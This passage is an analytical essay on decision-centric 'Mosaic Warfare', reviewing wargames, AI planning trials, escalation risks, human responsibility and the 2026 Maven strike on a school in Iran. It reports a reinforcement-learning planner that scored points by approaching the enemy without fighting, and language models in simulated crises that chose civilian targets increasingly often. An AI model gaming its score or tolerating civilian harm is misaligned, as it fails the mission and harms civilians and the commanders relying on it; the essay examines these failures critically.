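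Lamb, Grana and O'Donoughue (2021) found in *The Benefits of Fractionation in Competitive Resource Allocation* that small units also help a force cope with breakdowns, but only where resources are scarce. When the two sides have just one type of resource, the gains from splitting up are generally largest against an opponent that keeps its forces in big blocks, so they would shrink if a rival bought small units too.

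Both sides in Colonel Blotto commit their forces once, without seeing or reacting to each other. The model has no AI and no measure of decision speed, so it supports the force design but not the claims about faster decisions. Grana and colleagues recommend adding realistic kill chains, a mix of large and small platforms, and weapons that run out of ammunition.

### Coordination and numbers

RAND's *Modeling Rapidly Composable, Heterogeneous, and Fractionated Forces* (2021) describes a second model, which simulates individual platforms dealing with targets. Some platforms carry every capability and others carry only a few. The specialized platforms raised the tempo against simple targets, which need few capabilities, but helped against complex targets only when they were well coordinated. A target that needs a sensor, a jammer and a missile may occupy three small units, which have to reach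 it at the right time, whereas one large platform can arrive with all three. RAND compared several ways of coordinating the units and concluded that coordination needed investment most.

O'Donoughue, McBirney and Persons, in *Distributed Kill Chains*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing a Mosaic force with the human immune system. The immune system survives the loss of many cells, but it keeps huge numbers of specialized ones in reserve and sometimes attacks the body. A Mosaic force might likewise be resilient but inefficient, with so many units that a central headquarters would struggle to direct them. They also reproduce DARPA's own plan for reaching Mosaic Warfare, which lists human decision-makers as the limit on scale even at the final stage.

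In *Experimenting with the Mosaic Warfare Concept*, Cayirci and colleagues (2022), researchers for the Qatari armed forces, simulated many small, weak units against fewer strong ones, without any command system. Each strong unit could take five times as many hits as a weak one, and both kinds were equally accurate. The weak units did better once they outnumbered the strong ones by more than two to one, and above six to one they destroyed every strong unit. The number and toughness of units mattered much more than accuracy.

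Lanchester's square law, a classic model of attrition, gives nearly the same threshold. Under this law, a force's strength equals the quality of each unit times the square of the number of units. If the strong units are five times tougher, the weak side needs √5 times as many units, about 2.24 for each strong one, to break even. So the Mosaic side won this simulation through numbers. The researchers scored success by the share of the enemy destroyed, so their results favor small units in a war of attrition, which the CSBA proposal is meant to avoid.

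### Trials of AI planning

CSBA had to assume that planning software would work. The Air Force's DASH experiments in 2025 are the best evidence so far that part of it does. The first, in April, brought officers and software developers together for two weeks to build prototype tools, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The second tested choosing the best available weapon for a target, a narrower job than that of CSBA's control system. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that the machines returned results in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams.

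The third experiment came closer to what CSBA had in mind, because the tools wrote whole courses of action. The best tool's plans were viable about twice as often as the humans'. But the scenario combined several services and domains, which Air Force training does not usually cover (Breaking Defense, *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). The humans' low score may partly reflect an unfamiliar task, and a joint staff that had practiced it would be a fairer comparison. The comparison also uses the best of several tools, which the Air Force could identify only after testing them all.

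An Army project had much less success with a smaller problem. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), by Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, describes software meant to plan an attack for a squad of about ten soldiers against a similar enemy squad. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error according to a score. Corbett trained it in a virtual copy of a training village in California, which ran at 50 times normal speed on a $4,000 to $5,000 desktop computer. He set a six-hour limit because small units often have only a few hours to plan.

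All five versions finished within the limit, in about two and a half to four hours, but none fought well enough to count as a success. Three averaged around 8 points per attempt without ever killing an enemy. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, plus 0.45 for each enemy killed, while each decision that brought the squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002. Without kills, the squad could earn points only by moving closer, so the software had probably learned to approach without fighting. The only version that killed any enemies averaged one kill and half a loss per attempt, and scored only about 2.

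Corbett attributes the failure to the software settling early on a plan that was better than similar plans but far from the best. He now proposes to start the software from the squad leader's own plan and let it improve on that, but he has not yet tested this. Starting there would save time but tie the software to ordinary tactics, whereas CSBA wanted software to find plans that people would miss. The trial used a small program on one computer, so it does not show what larger AI systems can do. The failure illustrates how a planner can earn a high score without accomplishing its mission, which is also a risk for CSBA's figure of merit.

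*Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a 2025 study by Jensen and Strohmeyer for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, used AI to compare three designs for small staffs with AI agents. The first design gives each existing staff section its own agent. In the second, teams of agents offer the commander competing plans. In the third, the "Adaptive Staff", people work with a planning agent while other agents keep revising the plan to reflect supplies, readiness and the enemy's likely routes.

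The researchers held three workshops with experienced officers, then used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to assess the designs against a Chinese blockade, missile campaign and landing. All three rated the Adaptive Staff best. Their agreement is weak evidence, because the models were trained on much of the same text and may share the same mistakes. Their assessments also cannot replace a trial of the staff. Jensen and Strohmeyer present their work as a proof of concept and call for a long series of experiments with outside evaluators. The Pentagon's AI office funded the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI.

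### Does faster planning win battles?

None of these trials shows that faster planning leads to better results in battle. The published DASH figures measure whether plans are viable, and a viable plan can still lose to an opponent who reacts well. In CSBA's third game, the faster team won, but it also had different forces, more people and an enemy that followed a script. In the urban tournament, speed helped the teams that could handle their equipment, but many others had too much to manage.

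The value of faster planning also depends on how long the rest of the cycle takes. In the third DASH experiment, software cut planning from about 19 minutes to under one. If the resulting action takes two hours, the length of the shortest turn in CSBA's games, saving 18 minutes shortens the whole cycle by about 13 percent. If the action takes six hours, the saving is about 5 percent, and most of the remaining time is spent moving ships, aircraft and troops. Against a cruise missile 20 minutes away, the same software would leave 19 minutes to respond instead of one.

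## Escalation, human judgement and the pace of military AI adoption

Clark and colleagues expect that a force an enemy cannot predict will prevent wars as well as win them. An enemy can count a conventional force's ships and missiles, build enough of its own to beat them, and attack with confidence. It is harder to know what to build against a force that keeps changing its mix of units, so a government planning an attack should be less sure of success and more likely to hold back.

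The proposal addresses the risk that China or Russia might seize nearby territory before US forces could arrive. After the Cold War, the United States deterred regional powers by threatening to reverse their gains. Reversing Chinese or Russian gains would mean deploying under missile fire and risking nuclear war. US forces therefore need to make a seizure look likely to fail, and Clark and colleagues think that creating uncertainty for the adversary can do this with fewer forces than attrition would require.

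Whether uncertainty deters an attack depends on the leader's attitude to risk. Suppose a government would gain 10 points from a successful attack and lose 10 from a failed one, so attacking is worthwhile on average if the chance of success is above 50 percent. Its analysts put the chance at 60 percent. If the US force then becomes unreadable, their estimate widens to anywhere from 30 to 90 percent, but the average is still 60. A cautious leader may now hold back, but one who goes by the average will still attack, and a gambler may be drawn by the possibility of 90 percent. To deter all three, the United States has to lower the estimate, which means letting the enemy see some of what the force can do.

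The CSBA report concedes that the same uncertainty could also provoke a rival to strike first. Small units near an enemy's coast could make this more likely, because they might attack without the visible build-up that normally gives warning. But Clark and colleagues point out that today's large formations can also escalate a confrontation. A few drone boats may look less threatening than a carrier group.

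The proposed remedy is a mixed forward force in which large crewed ships would provide predictability and small units would handle surveillance and gray-zone incidents. If fighting began, the small units would engage while the large ships withdrew. The mix would vary by region, often with a larger share of small units against great powers than against regional powers. This creates the most uncertainty in confrontations with great powers, where a misreading could lead to nuclear war.

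Clark and colleagues also suggest adding small units in the Persian Gulf if China and Japan were fighting in the East China Sea, to keep Iran uncertain while most US forces were busy. Iran might be deterred, or it might conclude that the United States was overstretched. CSBA's wargames don't show which is more likely.

### Less time to stop a crisis

Faster decisions could also leave political leaders less time to stop a crisis. James Johnson, a political scientist then at the University of Aberdeen, warns in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that a false alarm from software in an unfamiliar situation could set off an escalatory spiral. He doubts that limiting AI to tactical decisions would contain the danger, because tactical decisions have strategic effects.

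Johnson draws on Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, which singles out systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Such systems are hard to organize. Complexity means that parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, so people on the spot need freedom to respond, but tight coupling means that failures spread fast, so someone at the center needs to be able to stop them.

When jamming divides a Mosaic force into cells, one commander's mistake need not spread to the others. But every cell runs the same control software, so a software error, such as misreading a radar signal, could appear in all of them at once. A president who wanted to halt an attack would also have to reach any lieutenant whose cell had lost contact. Clark and colleagues explain how such a cell would keep fighting but not how it would learn of a ceasefire. Orders could expire unless a superior renewed them, but then an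 enemy could stop the attack by jamming the renewal.

Attacking the enemy's ability to make decisions adds to the risk of escalation. Leaders who cannot tell what US forces intend may miss signs that those forces are holding back or that a way out of the war is on offer. If their communications are disrupted, they may also be unable to order a halt, even if they want one.

By speeding up planning, software could give commanders more time to think or consult a superior. The proposal gives them little reason to use the time this way, since it measures success partly by how quickly they impose dilemmas on an adversary.

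In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, play governments in 90 simulated crises. All three chose some civilian targets. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. A score for the civilian harm the models tolerated rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These are older, general-purpose models, and no officer reviewed their choices, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a current military system would err. The rise over time is still a reason to test planning software over whole crises instead of single decisions.

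### Understanding the enemy

Johnson's main objection concerns orientation, the step in Boyd's loop that decision-centric warfare attacks. Boyd thought that people orient themselves through culture, past experience and unfolding circumstances, and that observations mean little without orientation. In Johnson's account, machine learning extends patterns from past data, whereas a commander facing something new has to work out the best explanation for it. Data are also scarcest for the decisions with the highest stakes. There is almost no record of nuclear war to learn from, so a model would depend on simulations.

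Johnson was criticizing JADC2, and his objection applies less directly to CSBA's control system, where the commander supplies the estimate of the enemy and the software looks for plans that fit it. But the software also has to predict each plan's outcome, which requires some model of how the enemy will react.

The objection has also weakened since 2022, because newer models can handle many problems unlike those in their training data. Checking their answers is the harder problem. Experts can tell whether a plan includes the right sensor for the weather, but nobody can confirm a prediction about an enemy's intentions before acting on it.

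Human review may not catch such mistakes. Johnson cites research on automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much) that found people defer to machines more when a task is demanding, stressful and rushed. The junior commanders in CSBA's proposal would work in those conditions, without a staff to offer a second opinion.

### Who is responsible?

In *Bad, Mad, and Cooked*, S. Kate Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, raises a related objection and explicitly applies it to Mosaic Warfare. Devitt adds a third group, "cooked apples", to the "bad apples" who commit war crimes and the "mad apples" whose judgement has broken down. Cooked apples are decent people whom a military puts in an impossible position. Devitt holds that people are morally responsible for a decision only if they are free to make it, know the situation and are able to act. If software runs a battle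 faster than people can think, they lose track of the situation and so lack the knowledge that responsibility requires.

Devitt's civilian example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. Legal blame fell on the driver, who had been looking at a phone, and not on Uber. Devitt accepts that an attentive driver could have braked, but argues that decades of research had shown how badly people monitor a machine that rarely fails.

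Suppose the control system gives a lieutenant three plans, each covering eight tasks. At 30 seconds per task, reading all three takes 12 minutes. If the enemy will arrive in five minutes, the lieutenant can study one plan properly or pick the one with the highest score. The lieutenant approves a plan either way, but in the second case does so without knowing much about what it will do.

Clark and colleagues would answer that people set the tasks and machines only work out how to do them. They also want training to cover how the software works. This division of labour protects responsibility for goals better than responsibility for methods. An officer chooses to attack a radar, but the software proposes the weapon, the route and the timing, and whether civilians die may depend on those details.

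One answer is to build more of the commander's judgement into the system beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual demand for "meaningful human control" assumes simple machines under close supervision. It proposes "meaningful human command" instead, based on the commander's intent, which is a statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state.

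Giving software the commander's intent as well as a list of tasks could prevent some errors. If the task is to sink six landing ships and the ships turn for home, software given only the task will keep attacking. Software also told that the purpose was to prevent a landing could stop and ask for instructions, provided it understood the purpose well enough to recognise that the attack might no longer be needed. Hepworth and colleagues judge that machines can meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. They illustrate their idea with an imagined operation, so it still needs a trial.

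Devitt likewise wants extensive simulation and exercises before a war, so that commanders learn the limits of what their systems might do. Both proposals have people exercise judgement earlier, when they have time to think. They work best for situations that someone foresaw, which limits their use under the CSBA proposal, where a force is valued for acting unexpectedly.

### How the concept could speed adoption

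Critics also worry that decision-centric warfare gives militaries reasons to adopt AI before it is ready. The CSBA report contains four such reasons, which reinforce one another.

Human staffs could not manage the many units in CSBA's Mosaic force without control software. A military that bought the drones and boats first would then find it hard to reject the software, even if it was disappointing. This pressure has limits, since Ukraine has used large numbers of drones with uneven software and a lot of delegation. The Mosaic force would also have taken only about 4 percent of projected procurement spending, so most of the military could still fight without the software.

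Commanders would rely on the software more as they came to trust it. At first, officers would scrutinize its plans and staffs would issue the orders. As it built up a good record, commanders might accept more of its advice, and it could eventually send orders itself. That is more careful than handing over control at the start, but a good record can mislead. If a system makes a disastrous error once in 200 operations, there is a 78 percent chance that it will get through its first 50 without one. It would take about 600 operations without such an error to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below one in 200. A military at peace would have to run most of those as exercises and simulations, in which the enemy may behave differently than in war.

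Clark and colleagues warn that rivals might adopt decision-centric warfare first, and that the Pentagon could become "the victim of disruption" if it uses AI only to improve its current methods. Their evidence that China and Russia value information in war is good, but it does not establish that either is close to fielding a decision-centric force. The warning is also hard to reconcile with their hope of a "prolonged advantage", since they expect commercial investment to spread the next generation of technology widely. They reply that an advantage can come from using a technology differently. In the early Cold War, for example, the US Navy gained an advantage over Soviet submarines by using passive sonar to hunt them instead of waiting to defend against them.

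The Pentagon should buy differently. At present it looks for a gap in what its forces can do and writes detailed requirements for a system to fill it. Clark and colleagues would relax the requirements for each unit, because others in the group could make up for its weaknesses. They would also:

- invite open-ended ideas and drop the weak ones after early simulations or experiments;
- make more use of Middle-Tier Acquisition, a faster route for prototypes that does not need an existing requirement;
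- assign part of the budget to missions, such as hunting submarines, instead of to individual weapons;
- let maintenance and operational units develop some equipment themselves.

Under these reforms, simulation or experiment would still come before expensive development, but there are many combinations of units to test. A force with 20 kinds of unit has 15,504 possible groups of five different kinds. Testers could cover only a small share of them, and the control system might choose an untested one in battle. Relaxed requirements make this worse, because a unit's weakness may matter only when the unit meant to cover for it is missing.

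Clark and colleagues suggest starting with an experimental force and expect adoption to be gradual, taking a decade or more. They also state that their research does not conclusively prove the concept's value. Yet they conclude that it is "the best opportunity" the Pentagon has to counter its rivals sustainably, which is a strong recommendation to base on three wargames with a scripted enemy.

### What has driven adoption so far

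It is much harder to show that the concept has sped up adoption. RAND ran a game about acquiring a Mosaic force and found the Pentagon's processes too slow for it. That finding supports CSBA's case for reform, but it also means the concept had not yet overcome the obstacles to its adoption.

The Pentagon's interest in military AI is also older than decision-centric warfare. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) examines 7,187 documents from Pentagon calls for research proposals between 2007 and 2023. In 2010 DARPA was already asking for a camera that could recognize and report suspicious activity. The paper identifies distributed warfighting as one of three themes in DARPA's calls for battlefield AI, so the agency wanted some of what CSBA describes. DARPA also paid for the CSBA study, which was partly a product of that interest.

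The calls also followed fashions in civilian research. In 2017 and 2018, some cited the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, and several ruled out proposals that used it. From about 2020 they presented AI as inevitable, although Widder and colleagues found no clear public success in military use to explain the change. The CSBA report came out in 2020, but the influence of civilian research is a simpler explanation, since new techniques regularly appeared in the calls soon after they became prominent among researchers. Calls for proposals record only what officials hoped to fund, which may differ from what they bought.

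Drinkall lists eight US initiatives for AI decision support between May 2024 and July 2025. The closest to CSBA's control system is Thunderforge, which Scale AI is building with Anduril and Microsoft to draft plans and test courses of action in simulated wargames. Its first users are the Indo-Pacific and European commands, which are large headquarters with their own staffs, whereas CSBA wanted the software mainly for junior officers who have none. None of the eight descriptions mentions the small, recombinable units that CSBA's system was designed to control, so the Pentagon is buying planning software without the force CSBA proposed to go with it.

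Commercial progress explains this pattern better. Most of the listed initiatives involve companies that sell general-purpose AI or build on it, and Drinkall notes that OpenAI, Google and Meta have all dropped bans on military use from their policies. The Pentagon needed no new theory of war to buy a capable product that already existed. CSBA's ideas may still have influenced what officials wanted these products to do. A stronger claim would need evidence such as budget documents that cite the concept, or purchases that pair the software with large numbers of small units.

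Competition with China probably adds to the pressure. Johnson describes an article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, which predicts that AI will automate the OODA loop for autonomous weapons and replace more human observation and judgement. Johnson criticizes both the article and the Pentagon for not considering the strategic consequences. Each side can cite the other's plans as a reason to hurry. China's own approach, which Clark and colleagues call System Destruction Warfare, targets the key components and communications of US forces. A force that can regroup is partly an answer to this approach. Chinese planners could respond by attacking what a Mosaic force cannot easily replace, such as its shared software or the ships that carry its drones.

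### Maven and the Iran war

The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, is the hardest case for advocates of faster military decisions. Palantir's Maven system helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

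Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by November 26.

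A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but people may have spent longer on each. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes per target, and planners may have prepared many of the targets before the war. To judge whether speed caused the mistake, one would need to know how long people spent on the school, what they saw and who ignored the warnings.

The case is only loosely connected to decision-centric warfare. Clark and colleagues cited the early Project Maven as their example of AI that only speeds up existing work. Maven has since grown, and the 2024 contract that Drinkall lists was for combining sensor data and detecting threats across US commands, which is closer to the control system CSBA proposed. But striking 1,000 targets in a day is a faster version of the precision bombing that CSBA wanted the military to move beyond, and nothing in the reports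 suggests that small units regrouped to confuse Iranian commanders.

The strike is still relevant to the proposal, because a control system would rely on the same kind of target information. If a database lists a school as a military building, software will plan an attack on it however well it combines drones and missiles, and if a commander is offered three plans, all of them may contain the same error. Software might also help catch such errors. Devitt cites a Center for Naval Analyses study of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, which proposed using AI to compare earlier estimates with fresh images shortly before an attack. This check takes time and needs recent images, and someone has to be willing to cancel the strike when it raises a warning.
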